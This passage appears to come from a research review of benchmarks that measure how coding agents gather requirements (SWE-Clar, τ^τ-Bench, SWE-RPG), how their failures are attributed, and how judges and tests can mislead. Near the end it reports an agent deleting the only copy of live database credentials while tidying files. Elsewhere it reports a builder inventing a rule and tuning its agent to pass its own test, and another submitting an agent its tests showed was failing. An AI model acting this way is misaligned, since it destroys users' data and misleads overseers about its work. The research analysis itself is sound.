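For both models, a little over half the loss disappears when the agent has all the information. These estimates are rough: the 95% interval for the recovered part is 14 to 37 points for Luna and 20 to 43 for Flash.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Luna fails 17.3% of requirement units in the usual setting. Giving it complete requirements recovers 10.5 of those points, or 61%, compared with 51% of the lost tasks. For Flash, the figures are 60% and 52%. Recovering a unit completes a task only if every other unit passes too.

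The recovered points can't all be attributed to poor questioning. The client would probably have given some of the missing information only in reply to a narrower question, and a more forthcoming client would have left less to recover. The agent may also find a full specification easier to use than scattered replies. The remaining 25 points weren't all lost to coding mistakes either, because Luna's clarification score was only 93.1% even with everything supplied. The agent may have failed some of those tasks because it misread a requirement it had been given.

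### An average effect and a single failure

The researchers kept the model, tasks and tests the same and changed only the information the agent had about the requirements. The difference between 49% and 75% is therefore causal evidence of how that information affects the average score, but it doesn't identify which of Luna's 51 failures came from missing information.

Statisticians have studied this gap in medicine and law. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses women who sued Pfizer because they developed diabetes after taking its drug Lipitor. A trial can estimate how much a drug raises the risk of diabetes, but trial data alone usually give only a range for the probability that a particular woman would have stayed healthy without it.

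The range that Dawid and Musio derive also applies to Luna. Let PC be the probability that a task that failed after clarification would have passed with complete requirements. Treating the measured rates as exact,

1 − 0.25/0.51 ≤ PC ≤ min(1, 0.75/0.51)

so PC lies between 51% and 100%. The lower limit comes from counting. Only 25 tasks fail with complete requirements, so at least 26 of the 51 failures would have gone away. The upper limit would hold if all 25 of those tasks came from the 49 that Luna had completed after clarification. That is hard to believe, since it would mean that better information ruined 25 good projects, but the two averages don't exclude it. If complete information never hurts, PC is exactly 51%. Even then, the figure is the same for every failed task and doesn't pick out any of them.

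If Luna failed task 40 after the conversation and passed it with complete requirements, missing information may not be the cause, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and settings ten times each in two harnesses, on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The overall score of a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from its worst run to its best. This is too small to explain Luna's 26-point gain, but results on individual tasks were much less stable. One agent would solve an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, which leaves 37% with mixed results. The best agent in the study had mixed results on 27%. To attribute a single task's failure to missing information, evaluators would have to run that task many times under each condition and compare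 the pass rates.

### What other experiments add or remove

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to test which information matters. It gave coding agents correct versions of five kinds of information that they normally have to find themselves, such as where to edit the code. The most useful was the set of tests that the repaired program had to pass. Replacing the test code with a plain description of the required behaviour reduced the tests' contribution by only 4%, so the tests had evidently helped mainly by making clear what the software should do.

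*RealSWE* (2026) removed information from requests instead. In bug reports, removing three fields, including the code that reproduces the bug and details of the environment, changed the success rate by only 1.8 points on average. A statement of the desired behaviour was consistently valuable. This fits the findings on tests, since code that reproduces a bug shows what goes wrong but not necessarily what should happen.

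The gains in *ORACLE-SWE* were not additive, because one kind of information can make another more useful. A test that reveals what is wrong helps an agent more if it already knows where to edit. The gain credited to each kind of information therefore depends on what else the agent knows. SWE-Clar avoids this problem by supplying everything at once, but this also means the experiment can't show which missing requirements lowered performance most.

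Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, estimate the value of clarification without a simulated client. They wrote 48 tasks in a complete version and six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Whenever an agent asks for information, they replace its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. If C is 1 for a run that asks and 0 otherwise, J is the run's actual result and F is that average, the estimate for the run is

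(1 − C)J + CF

As Huang and colleagues state, the formula assumes that asking restores all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had had that information from the start. SWE-Clar shows that this can be far off. If Luna asked at least one question on every task, the formula would predict a completion rate of 75%, but Luna completed 49% of tasks after a real exchange. Clarification closed 62% of the gap between the completion rates with no client and with complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. *LHAW* (2026) found a similar shortfall after removing information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise always complete in at least one of three attempts. The rate fell to 47% without that information and rose to 78% when the agent could ask the user, recovering 58% of the loss.

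### Checking the tests with right and wrong programs

All of these results depend on acceptance tests that are strict enough to fail bad software but not so strict that they fail good software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes an overly strict test in an earlier benchmark. The test required a program to issue a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. The task description didn't mention a warning, so even an agent that did everything in the description would have failed.

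Li and colleagues checked for both faults by running each task's tests on a reference program, an equivalent program, and a program that deliberately broke one requirement. The equivalent program can expose tests that depend on details of the reference, and the wrong program can expose tests that miss a violation. All the reference and equivalent programs passed every test, and the tests for the broken requirement rejected every wrong program. The starter code passed none of the 512 units, so an agent couldn't earn credit by leaving it unchanged.

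The check for loose tests breaks one requirement per task, so it covers only 100 of the 512 units, and for each it shows only that the tests catch one particular mistake. The check for strict tests covers every unit, but with only one alternative program per task, and an agent may find a valid design that neither program uses. Reading the cases where the answer and the code get different results would be an easy way to look for remaining faults. A correct answer with failing code may indicate an overly strict test, and an incorrect answer with passing code may indicate a loose one.

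### Model judges and model-written materials

The clarification score depends heavily on how the judge separates correct answers from partial ones. Luna gave 227 partial answers and Astra 89. If partial answers earned full credit, Luna would score about 94% and Astra about 96%, a gap of two points instead of nearly sixteen. Luna's code passed the tests for about 81% of the requirements it had answered partially, which suggests that many of those answers, like the one in task 015, left out things Luna could implement correctly. A low clarification score may therefore partly reflect brief answers. The implementation score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use a judge.

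Li and colleagues report that manual checks confirmed the judge's labels on a sample of answers, but they give no sample size or rate of agreement. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) published such figures for *ReqElicitGym*, a benchmark for interviewing clients about websites. They replayed 33 interviews with real people, replaced each interviewee's replies with a simulated client's, and checked whether the two disclosed requirements at the same points. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. The simulated client disclosed something the person had held back in 8% of the relevant cases, and held back something the person had disclosed in 13%. The check was somewhat easier than normal use, because Jin and colleagues told the simulated client which questions were relevant. Their model judge agreed with human experts about as well, with a kappa just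 above 0.7. Similar figures for SWE-Clar would be most useful for judging how reliably it distinguishes correct from partial answers.

Some of the competing models also helped to build or run the evaluation. Astra extracted the requirements and helped to write the questions, tests and reference programs, and then came first on both scores. It may find it easier to understand requirements that it worded itself. The two human reviewers checked the materials for consistency, which would not remove such an advantage. Astra's four-point lead on implementation is within the margin of error. Luna acted as the client, supervisor and judge, but it had the lowest clarification score of the nine models, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers. Li and colleagues have published the tasks, tests and prompts, so another team could repeat the evaluation with a different client and judge.

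## τ^τ-Bench: planting known facts and checking which ones the builder found

SWE-Clar's evaluators find out what an agent captured by asking it. Benchmark makers can also decide in advance where to put each requirement, then check where the agent looked, as Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues did in *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"). The benchmark came out in September 2026 from Princeton University and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses.

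In each task, a coding agent called the builder works in a sandbox to build a customer-service agent for an airline, retailer, telecom company or bank. The finished agent then serves simulated customers. The builder starts with the company's records and an interface to its database. Some tasks add a simulated client, faults in the interface or existing code to take over. The finished agent must run on models from a fixed menu and stay within a budget for each conversation.

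### From a policy to planted facts

The policies come from τ-bench, an earlier family of benchmarks that test finished customer-service agents. Shi and colleagues split each policy into atomic facts, statements that can be checked one at a time, such as the amount of a fee. They check by hand that the facts together cover the whole policy. Language models then write the records a business might keep, including emails, call transcripts, screenshots and flowcharts. Each record is assigned a list of facts, and a program checks that the record includes them. An audit removes any amount, date or rule that neither a fact nor the company's database supports.

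One banking example concerns the fee for using another bank's cash machine. An email thread gives three facts about the Evergreen account: the fee is 1% of the withdrawal, it cannot exceed $2.50, and it is based on the cash dispensed, not the amount requested. A customer who requests $200 but gets $60 because the machine runs short pays 60 cents. The fee on a $500 withdrawal is capped at $2.50. The same thread mentions an uncapped fee of 1.5% that the bank considered and rejected, so a builder that skims it could pick up the wrong rate.

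The records for this part of the bank's policy contain 145 facts in 26 files, plus 60 files with no facts. Shi and colleagues also try to remove clues that would give away the useful files. For example, the largest file of each type must contain no facts.

A builder might also know a policy from its training data, because the τ-bench policies are public. The researchers therefore renamed the airline and the retailer and replaced every value in their policies. They kept the telecom and banking values because they saw much less memorisation there. In those two domains, evaluators can be a little less sure that a builder got a correct value from the records rather than from its training data.

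### Facts that only the client knows

In 20 of the 53 tasks, some facts are missing from the records or appear there in conflicting versions, and the builder can get the correct ones only by asking the client. A program assembles the client's instructions from the list of facts, so the evaluators know exactly what the client can disclose. In one retail task, the client holds 19 facts. Thirteen appear in no record, and the records disagree on the other six, for which only the client knows the current version. The client answers fully when the builder raises one of these points, but volunteers nothing and refuses to recite the rules.

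Comparing the conversation with the list shows which facts the builder never asked about. In one attempt at this task, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the client for the exact sentence to use when transferring a customer and for the current refund times. The client supplied both facts, and both were included in the finished agent, but the client never shared the other 17.

A question the builder never asked is stronger evidence about what it knew than a question the client answered. If no record holds a fact and the builder never asks about it, the builder can only guess. If the client discloses the fact, the builder may still misunderstand it or forget to use it, which is why SWE-Clar tests understanding separately. Likewise, a builder can open a file without taking in the rule it contains.

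Shi and colleagues could use this design to publish a capture rate for each builder, at least for the facts held by the client. Instead, they report how many questions the builders asked, which is a cruder measure because one question can recover two facts or none.

### Scoring the finished agent

The headline score uses only the finished agent's conversations with simulated customers, which the builder never sees. A conversation passes if the agent leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the right information. If T is the set of conversations, r(t) is the result of conversation t, c is the average spending per conversation and b is the budget, the score is

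S = max(0, (1/|T|) Σ r(t) − p), where p = max(0, c/b − 1)

An agent that passes 60% of its conversations and spends 20% more than its budget scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One expensive conversation doesn't lower the score if the average stays within the budget. An agent that spends twice its budget scores zero even if it passes every conversation.

The formula does not depend on how the builder worked. A builder that guesses the refund times gets the same credit as one that asks for them. The builder can also choose any architecture and divide the work into tools in any way, as long as the agent treats customers correctly.

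Builders can write their own test conversations, but these cover only the rules they know about. In the retail attempt described above, the agent passed all ten of the builder's tests but scored 59.7% on 134 held-out conversations, compared with 85.8% for an expert's version. The failures came from parts of the policy that the builder's tests did not cover.

A conversation can depend on many facts at once, so a failed conversation doesn't show which fact is missing. Failures are easier to trace in SWE-Clar, because each test belongs to a single requirement unit.

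### Banking and the other three domains

Shi and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, with one build per task. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first with 23.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 22.0%. The expert reference scored 82.2%.

| Domain | Tasks | Atomic facts | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retail | 6 | 119 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
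| Telecom | 6 | 155 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Banking | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% | 79.8% |

The overall score weights every task equally, and about two thirds of the tasks are in banking. If the four domains counted equally, Opus would score 45.7%. The weighting also affects the comparison between models, because Sol beat Opus in banking by 9.0% to 5.9%.

The expert, one of the benchmark's authors, worked with a model and knew every fact the builders had to find. The reference score also uses the strongest version measured for each domain and budget level. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* announcement describes the result as coming from a model paired with an engineer who has deep context, which could suggest a contest between people and machines. The reference score shows that much better agents are possible within the budgets, but not how well a human developer would do with only the records and the client.

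Shi and colleagues attribute the low banking scores mainly to the complexity of the domain, where one task can draw on as many as 580 facts. The number of facts can't fully explain the scores, since Opus did better in retail than in airline despite retail's larger policy. The demands of a single conversation also matter. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking domain with 97 tasks that needed an average of 18.6 documents each. Errors compound across documents as they do across requirements, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each document right would have everything it needed for only about 14% of such tasks.

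Using the documents was difficult too. In *τ-Knowledge*, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks when it had to search, and the best result with the necessary documents supplied was only 39.7%. Those models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason not to blame every banking failure on facts the builders missed.

### Where the builders stopped looking

In the tasks that cover the whole bank, each builder opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. The builders relied on keyword searches of all the records, and each ran between 22 and 53. The agents they built passed one conversation in 93, and one agent told a customer who wanted a credit card that it had no verified catalogue of the bank's cards.

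The builders saw more than the file count suggests, because a search can return lines from files they never opened. They also didn't need every file. But if files across the bank contained facts as often as the records on cash-machine fees do, about 500 files would have them, more than six times as many as any builder opened.

The builders made even less use of the client. The client held 19 facts in the retail tasks and 29 in the telecom tasks, but no builder in the audited runs asked more than four questions. One wrote its questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched three times for a memo that the records mentioned, then treated its absence as part of the task. It delivered an agent without the $2,500 limit, which one question to the client would have revealed.

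The instructions may be partly responsible. Shi and colleagues reproduce the main brief for the retail task, which describes the records, the tests and the budget but doesn't mention questioning the client. The builders had a tool for messaging the client, and other instructions may have explained it. Testing a brief that told builders to interview the client would help to separate the models' weaknesses from the prompt's.

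The researchers also planted faults in the company's interface, which provide another check with known answers. Every builder noticed when a booking request timed out after the booking had gone through. None noticed that some search results continued on another page, even when the marker for the next page appeared in a test transcript. Builders that reported the timeout to the client learned how to check whether a booking existed, and their agents recovered such bookings. An agent from a builder that didn't ask told a customer that a booking had failed when it had succeeded.

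Twenty-one builds produced agents that exceeded their budgets, and the penalty wiped out a positive score for ten of them. One builder submitted its agent even though its own tests repeatedly showed a quality score of 0.49 and spending at three times the budget. But most agents, if anything, spent too little. Their average spending ranged from 38% to 76% of the budget, depending on the builder, compared with 96% for the expert reference. The formula specifies the penalty for overspending, but the effect of underspending is less certain because Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the same agents would have done better with more expensive models.

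### Asking more questions and scoring higher

On the tasks with a client, builds averaged 0.50 when the builder asked four or more questions and 0.16 when it asked none. Sierra concludes that asking "pays off directly". This is plausible, since some facts were available only by asking, but the figures are a correlation, and other differences between the builds could explain much of the gap.

Twelve of the 20 client tasks are in banking, where scores are low whatever the builder does. If builders asked more questions in retail than in banking, the averages would differ even if the answers were useless. Careful reading could also produce the pattern. The questions that Shi and colleagues observed all arose from conflicts in the records or references to missing documents, so a builder that read more closely would find more to ask about and would probably build a better agent even without the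 answers. The gap may also be too large for the answers alone to explain, because they would have to change the result of about a third of the conversations, and four questions would leave most of the client's facts undisclosed.

Sierra gives a narrower comparison that excludes tasks that were hard even for the expert, keeping only those on which the reference agents scored 95% to 100%. Builds with no questions scored 5%, compared with 15% for one question and 25% for two. But only four client tasks qualify by the reference scores in the paper, three in banking and one in telecom, so six builders would supply at most 24 builds. A task that is easy for someone who knows all the facts may also still be hard for a builder that has to find them.

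Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a similar problem in their own data on attacks against agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attacks in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share doesn't by itself show that this route is especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which gave no clear sign that either route was more dangerous.

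τ^τ-Bench already includes three pairs of banking tasks that could support a better test. The tasks in each pair have the same subject, budget and model menu, and differ only in whether the client holds some of the facts. Comparing their scores would estimate how much a builder's score falls when facts move from the records to the client. Shi and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would resemble SWE-Clar's experiment with complete requirements. Evaluators could also test the value of asking by giving some builders the client's answers to questions they had not asked, and letting other builders continue without those answers.

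### A one-line hint about design

Shi and colleagues intervened on the telecom agent's design by giving the builder a one-line hint to route requests by the customer's intent and to review tool calls. The score rose from 31% to 67%. The researchers decided when the builder got the hint, so a more careful builder choosing a better design can't explain the gain. The hint also contained no policy facts, so if the gain is real, some of the telecom failures came from poor design and not from missing requirements.

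This fits what the builders did without advice. In 92% of builds, the finished agent was a single model calling tools in a loop. Some tasks started with code that routed requests by intent, but the builders replaced it, and one dismissed the routing as a defect.

Shi and colleagues do not say how many builds the 31% and 67% represent, and scores can vary widely when a builder repeats the same task. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol build the same feature for a tutoring agent three times under identical conditions. The scores were 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. If the 31% and 67% each come from a single build, the 36-point gain could be luck.

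Wang and colleagues also tested prescribing a design on two other tasks, with three builds for each condition. The average score barely changed for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, from 39.2 to 40.4, but fell from 29.6 to 7.4 for an agent that turns documents into slides. The design instructions for these tasks differed from the telecom hint, so the results don't contradict the telecom result, but they do show that design advice can lower scores. The telecom result supports trying that hint on similar agents, but it doesn't show how much poor architecture lowers scores in general.

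An intervention can also test an explanation of a single failed run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose what went wrong in a multi-agent run, change the suspected instruction or plan, and continue the run from that point. In their main tests, the changes turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided.

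Such experiments require runs that researchers can change and repeat, and *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists irreversible actions, outside systems and cost as obstacles. Restoring a run accurately is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment with random tool failures and restored them from identical copies. Depending on the failure rate, 9 or 20 of the restored runs diverged from the original because the copies did not include the position in the random number sequence. When the researchers saved that position too, no runs diverged.

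Cost is the more obvious obstacle for τ^τ-Bench. A build with Claude Opus 5 cost $42 on average, so ten builds with a hint and ten without would cost about $840 per task, not counting the cost of any conversations with customers.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one build per task, they can't tell how much results vary between repeated builds. The average over 53 tasks is steadier than any single result, but the two-point difference between Opus and Sol is too small to show which is the better builder.

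The simulated client is also easier to deal with than a real one. It is one language model with fixed requirements, whereas real projects often involve several people who disagree and change their minds. Shi and colleagues give no error rate for the client's answers, so builders may have missed some facts because the client made mistakes.

The method's main strength is that every fact has a known place and every deliberate conflict has a correct resolution that the client knows. That also makes the method hard to use outside a benchmark. In a real company, nobody may have decided what should happen in some cases, and a good developer has to notice this and get someone to decide. Without a complete list of requirements, evaluators also can't calculate what share of them a builder found.

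One builder in the study searched for a slide deck that the records cited but did not include, then made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. The evaluators could tell that the rule was invented because they had the full list of facts. On a real project, the test would also have passed, and someone would have had to ask the client to find out whether the rule existed.

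## SWE-RPG: reference answers for requirements, plan and code

τ^τ-Bench hides facts that were written for the benchmark, so it can identify which ones a builder missed. With a change to existing software, someone has to work out afterwards what a developer needed to know. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) does this for 163 changes to open-source projects. It has a reference for each stage of the work: the requirements that the original request left unstated, a plan for changing the code, and the patch that the project's developers accepted. When an agent fails, a model judge compares its trajectory with these references and decides which stage went wrong first.

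### A two-line fix and its references

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data. OpenRefine can import TSV files, which separate columns with tabs, and its trimStrings setting controls whether it removes spaces from the beginning and end of each value. A user reported that TSV import removed these spaces even with the setting turned off. The agent receives this report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has no client to question.

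The requirements reference is a set of questions that the request left open, with their answers. One question is whether the fix should change how OpenRefine treats spaces in every separator-based format. The answer is that only TSV import should change, and import of CSV files, which normally use commas, should work as before.

The plan's first step is to find the import code that handles TSV files. The next is to stop Univocity, the library that reads the files, from removing the spaces automatically. The accepted patch does this in two lines, one for leading and one for trailing spaces, and a test checks that an import keeps both.

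The headline score is the resolve rate, which is the share of runs in which the patch applies, the tests for the requested change pass, and no previously passing test fails. The questions and the plan do not affect this score.

### Working backwards from an accepted patch

Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 requests that developers had answered with an accepted change. They kept only those with relevant tests, a working environment, stable test results and reference answers that passed checking. The remaining 163 tasks are 113 bug fixes and 50 new features from 31 Python and Java projects. The projects average about 270,000 lines of code, and the accepted patches average 57 lines.

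To decide what counts as an unstated requirement, the researchers interviewed ten engineers at large technology companies about what they have to find out before they start coding. The interviews produced six categories and 57 example questions. Agents running on GPT-5.4 then read each request, the code and the accepted change, and wrote questions and answers in the same style. Another agent checked that evidence supported each answer and that the answer didn't reveal the implementation, and two of the researchers reviewed every reference.

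The tasks average 4.53 of these points each, many of which a client would not call requirements. Functional intent and business rules account for 1.81, and the other 2.72 (60%) concern technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, or data structures. The clinic in the earlier example would care whether patients get reminders, but not what the programmer names the function that sends them. Other evaluators might put some of these points under planning, which would reduce the share of failures attributed to requirements.

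An agent also wrote each plan from the accepted patch, and another agent matched each step to the part of the patch that implements it. A coding agent then followed the step, and an evaluator judged whether the resulting code was equivalent to that part. If it wasn't, another agent revised the step. This procedure shows that each plan is detailed enough to reproduce the accepted solution, but not that other plans would fail.

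Both references rely on hindsight, so they may include answers that nobody could have worked out from the request and the old code, for example if the developers chose between two reasonable behaviours while discussing the fix. *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in a similar benchmark of 528 feature additions. On 100 tasks, two reviewers found that the information given to the agent supported 174 of 185 code changes in the references and 251 of 256 plan steps. But RACE-Bench gives its agents the tests for the new feature. SWE-RPG's agents get only the request and the code, so they may be able to work out fewer of the reference points.

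### What the judge does with a trajectory

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each failed run after a filter removes long tool outputs irrelevant to the diagnosis. It assigns the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent deviated: requirements, planning, coding, or a catch-all category that includes timeouts. It separately checks which points in the reference requirements and reference plan the run covers.

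The judge chose the same stage as a consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failed runs (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 98%). It also agreed with people on 96% of 50 coverage decisions. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other before reaching a consensus, and list such a check as future work. The agreement suggests that the judge applies the rule much as a person would, but it isn't evidence that the rule finds the cause of a failure, since people and judge could agree on the earliest deviation in a run that failed for another reason.

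### Results for eighteen agents

Zhou and colleagues ran every combination of three harnesses and six models twice on each task, for a total of 5,868 runs. The agents resolved the task in 31.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 17.8% for Codex with MiniMax-M3 to 49.7% for OpenCode with Kimi K3.

Depending on the combination, 24.5% to 46.0% of runs failed at requirements, 7.4% to 37.4% at coding and 5.5% to 17.8% at planning. Overall, 46.7% of runs failed at requirements or planning, which is about two thirds of all failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering unstated requirements is the main bottleneck.

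Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their judge gave agents more than 9.2 out of 10 on average for understanding the goal of a request, even in failed runs, and the agents fell short mainly when they turned the goal into specific changes. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues score the agent's grasp of the overall goal, while Zhou and colleagues also count details such as naming conventions and data formats as requirements.

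The diagnosis can differ a lot between agents with similar headline scores. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two harnesses, as shares of all runs:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Failed at requirements | 26.4% | 40.5% |
| Failed at coding | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Failed at planning or for other reasons | 9.2% | 12.8% |

If the labels are right, a developer should work on requirements in Claude Code and give requirements and coding equal attention in Codex. But the harness may also affect how much the agent writes down, and therefore what the judge can find. Averaged over the six models, OpenCode and Claude Code resolved almost the same share of runs, 33.0% and 32.8%. Yet OpenCode's trajectories covered 43.8% of the plan points about where to edit, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code, and 24.8% of those about constraints and validation, compared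 with 41.6%. If OpenCode's agents had lacked that much necessary knowledge, they should have resolved fewer tasks, so they may well have known more than they wrote down.

In the OpenRefine task, an agent that edits only the TSV code leaves CSV import unchanged, whether or not it considered CSV files. If the agent doesn't mention CSV files, the judge has to decide whether it missed a requirement. SWE-Clar avoids this problem by questioning the agent in a separate run.

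### When another plan would work

An agent could also fix the OpenRefine bug by sending TSV files through the code that reads CSV files, with a tab as the separator, as long as that code keeps the spaces. If the agent then failed the test because of a typing mistake, its plan would differ from the reference plan, but the fault would be in the coding.

Zhou and colleagues anticipated this problem and instruct the judge, when scoring coverage, to accept different files, designs and orders of steps if they do the same job and respect the project's constraints. The rule is sensible, but they describe it only for the coverage scores, not for the separate prompt that assigns failures to stages. They also don't say how many of the cases people checked involved an alternative plan, which is where a judge is most likely to make mistakes.

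Liu and colleagues examined 457 successful runs and found that 127 (27.8%) passed the tests without fully matching the reference. GPT-5.5 classed 89 of the 127 as meaningfully different implementations, many of them smaller than the developers' own. In one, the agent passed timing data to a test report through an existing mechanism, while the developers had changed the report's code. No human checked these classifications, but if they are right, nearly one in five successful runs departed from the reference for a legitimate reason. Successful runs on the full benchmark matched the reference plans even less closely, covering only 52% to 57% of the steps on average.

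Departures from a reference are still somewhat informative. In RACE-Bench, patches that applied but failed their tests covered 35.7% less of the reference material than successful ones. Task difficulty could explain part of this gap, since agents are more likely both to stray from the reference and to fail when a task is hard.

Zhou and colleagues assign stages only to failed runs. Having SWE-RPG's judge label successful runs too, without telling it the outcome, would be a useful check. If it found a missed requirement in a third of the successes, a missed requirement in a failed run would be weak evidence that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a reason for concern from MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. One group of these faults, failures to verify work, was also frequent in successful runs.

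### Blaming the earliest departure

The argument for blaming the earliest stage is that later stages inherit its mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe evidence of this from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures, and the rest had other causes.

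The rule also favours early stages in the count. Suppose that requirements, planning and coding each go wrong in 40% of runs, independently, and that any fault makes the run fail. The shares of runs assigned to each stage are then

requirements: 0.4

planning: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

coding: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144

Of the 78.4% of runs that fail, 51% are attributed to requirements, 31% to planning and 18% to coding, even though all three stages go wrong equally often. This effect of stage order can't explain the whole pattern in SWE-RPG, where coding failures generally outnumber planning failures even though coding comes later. But it could explain a good part of why requirements failures outnumber coding failures.

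The earliest departure may also have nothing to do with the failure. An agent working on the OpenRefine task might never consider CSV files, edit only the TSV code, and add the line for leading spaces but forget the one for trailing spaces. The test would fail because of the forgotten line. Read strictly, the rule would still assign the failure to requirements, because the agent never established that CSV import should stay the same. A good judge might ignore that omission, but the published rule is to choose the earliest deviation, whether or not it contributed to the failure.

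An alternative is to divide the blame. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SWE-RPG, do this in *LoLBench* for 100 large changes to software such as Python and Kubernetes. They give each failed solution equal weight and split the blame for it among all the faults they detect, in proportion to their confidence in each. Misunderstood requirements received only about 6% of the blame, compared with a third for failing to find all the relevant code and 27% for editing.

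The different rule is only one possible reason for the low figure. LoLBench's agents have less to guess, because their tasks start from proposals of about 5,000 words, while SWE-RPG's requests average 301. LoLBench also treats finding the code as a separate stage, while SWE-RPG includes it in planning. Applying both rules to the same failed runs would show how much the choice of rule matters.

Telling a judge which convention to use for locating a failure can change its answers considerably. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the correct label for a failed run on airline tasks was the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A GPT-4o judge picked one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs. When the researchers told another judge which convention to use, its average answer moved from 28% of the way through the run to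 73%.

### Whether correcting a stage rescues the task

Zhou and colleagues report no experiment in which they corrected one stage and ran the agent again. They mostly word their conclusions cautiously, calling the diagnoses retrospective and saying that they suggest "candidate areas" for improvement. Calling requirements the main bottleneck goes further, because it implies that agents would resolve many more tasks if they recovered the missing requirements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a claim needs an experiment.

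The validation of the plans doesn't show how many failed runs would have succeeded with a good plan. A coding agent that received a reference step did reproduce the matching part of the patch, but the researchers revised steps that didn't work and kept only tasks whose references passed, so success was a condition for including a task.

The references would make a proper test fairly easy. Evaluators could give one group of agents the answers to the unstated questions, a second group the answers and the plan, and a third group neither, then compare resolve rates. Testing the label on a single failed run would be harder. Evaluators would have to restart the agent from before its first faulty edit, because supplying the requirement later would leave the bad code in place, and repeat the run to rule out luck.

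Experiments on another benchmark, LoLBench, give some idea of what to expect. Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of files and a specification of the programming interfaces, both taken from the accepted solution. The resolve rate rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. Information that belongs in a plan helped the agents solve many more tasks, though some of the gain may have come from learning the exact names that the tests use. Even with this information, the best agent failed about two thirds of the tasks.

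Liu and colleagues found that one agent, TraeAgent, often started editing before it had found all the files it needed, so they added a step requiring it to identify the files first. The modified agent resolved four of 16 tasks that the original had failed for this reason, but the share of necessary files it found rose only from 50% to 57%. It also failed some of the ten tasks they rechecked that the original had resolved. Some of the four successes could be luck, because the researchers did not rerun the original agent on the same 16 tasks.

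ORACLE-SWE gives the best support for putting requirements first. Li and colleagues found that tests helped agents mainly by clarifying the required behaviour. On all three sets of tasks, giving agents the tests helped more than giving them the exact places to edit. Agents given all five kinds of information solved at least 97% of the tasks. But the models were older than those in SWE-RPG, and the place to edit is only one part of a plan. The experiment makes requirements a reasonable first target for developers, though it can't confirm that missing requirements were the cause in the 24.5% to 46.0% of runs that SWE-RPG attributes to them.

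## Project takeover and vague instructions: counting what nobody asked for

SWE-RPG's judge looks for the point where a failed run first went wrong. Acceptance tests cover only what the client asked for, so a run that adds an unrequested feature, such as the clinic's loyalty-points page, often passes and gives the judge no failure to examine.

Unrequested work can do more harm than adding an unnecessary page. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and another held the only copy of the credentials for a live database. The agent deleted all five. The task still passed its completion check because the two rubbish files were gone.

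Tests can catch an addition that breaks something they cover. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer and a critic question a coding agent's plan. The task was to add one option to a function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and an agent without reviewers did it in 24 lines. In the reviewed version, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The agent then added a method, removed an existing setting and failed the hidden tests. The paper attributes the failure to scope creep, though the failure alone doesn't show which change caused it.

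To count what nobody asked for, evaluators have to decide where the request ends. Qu and colleagues write A for the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if

action ∉ A, and the action either changes the environment or reads sensitive data

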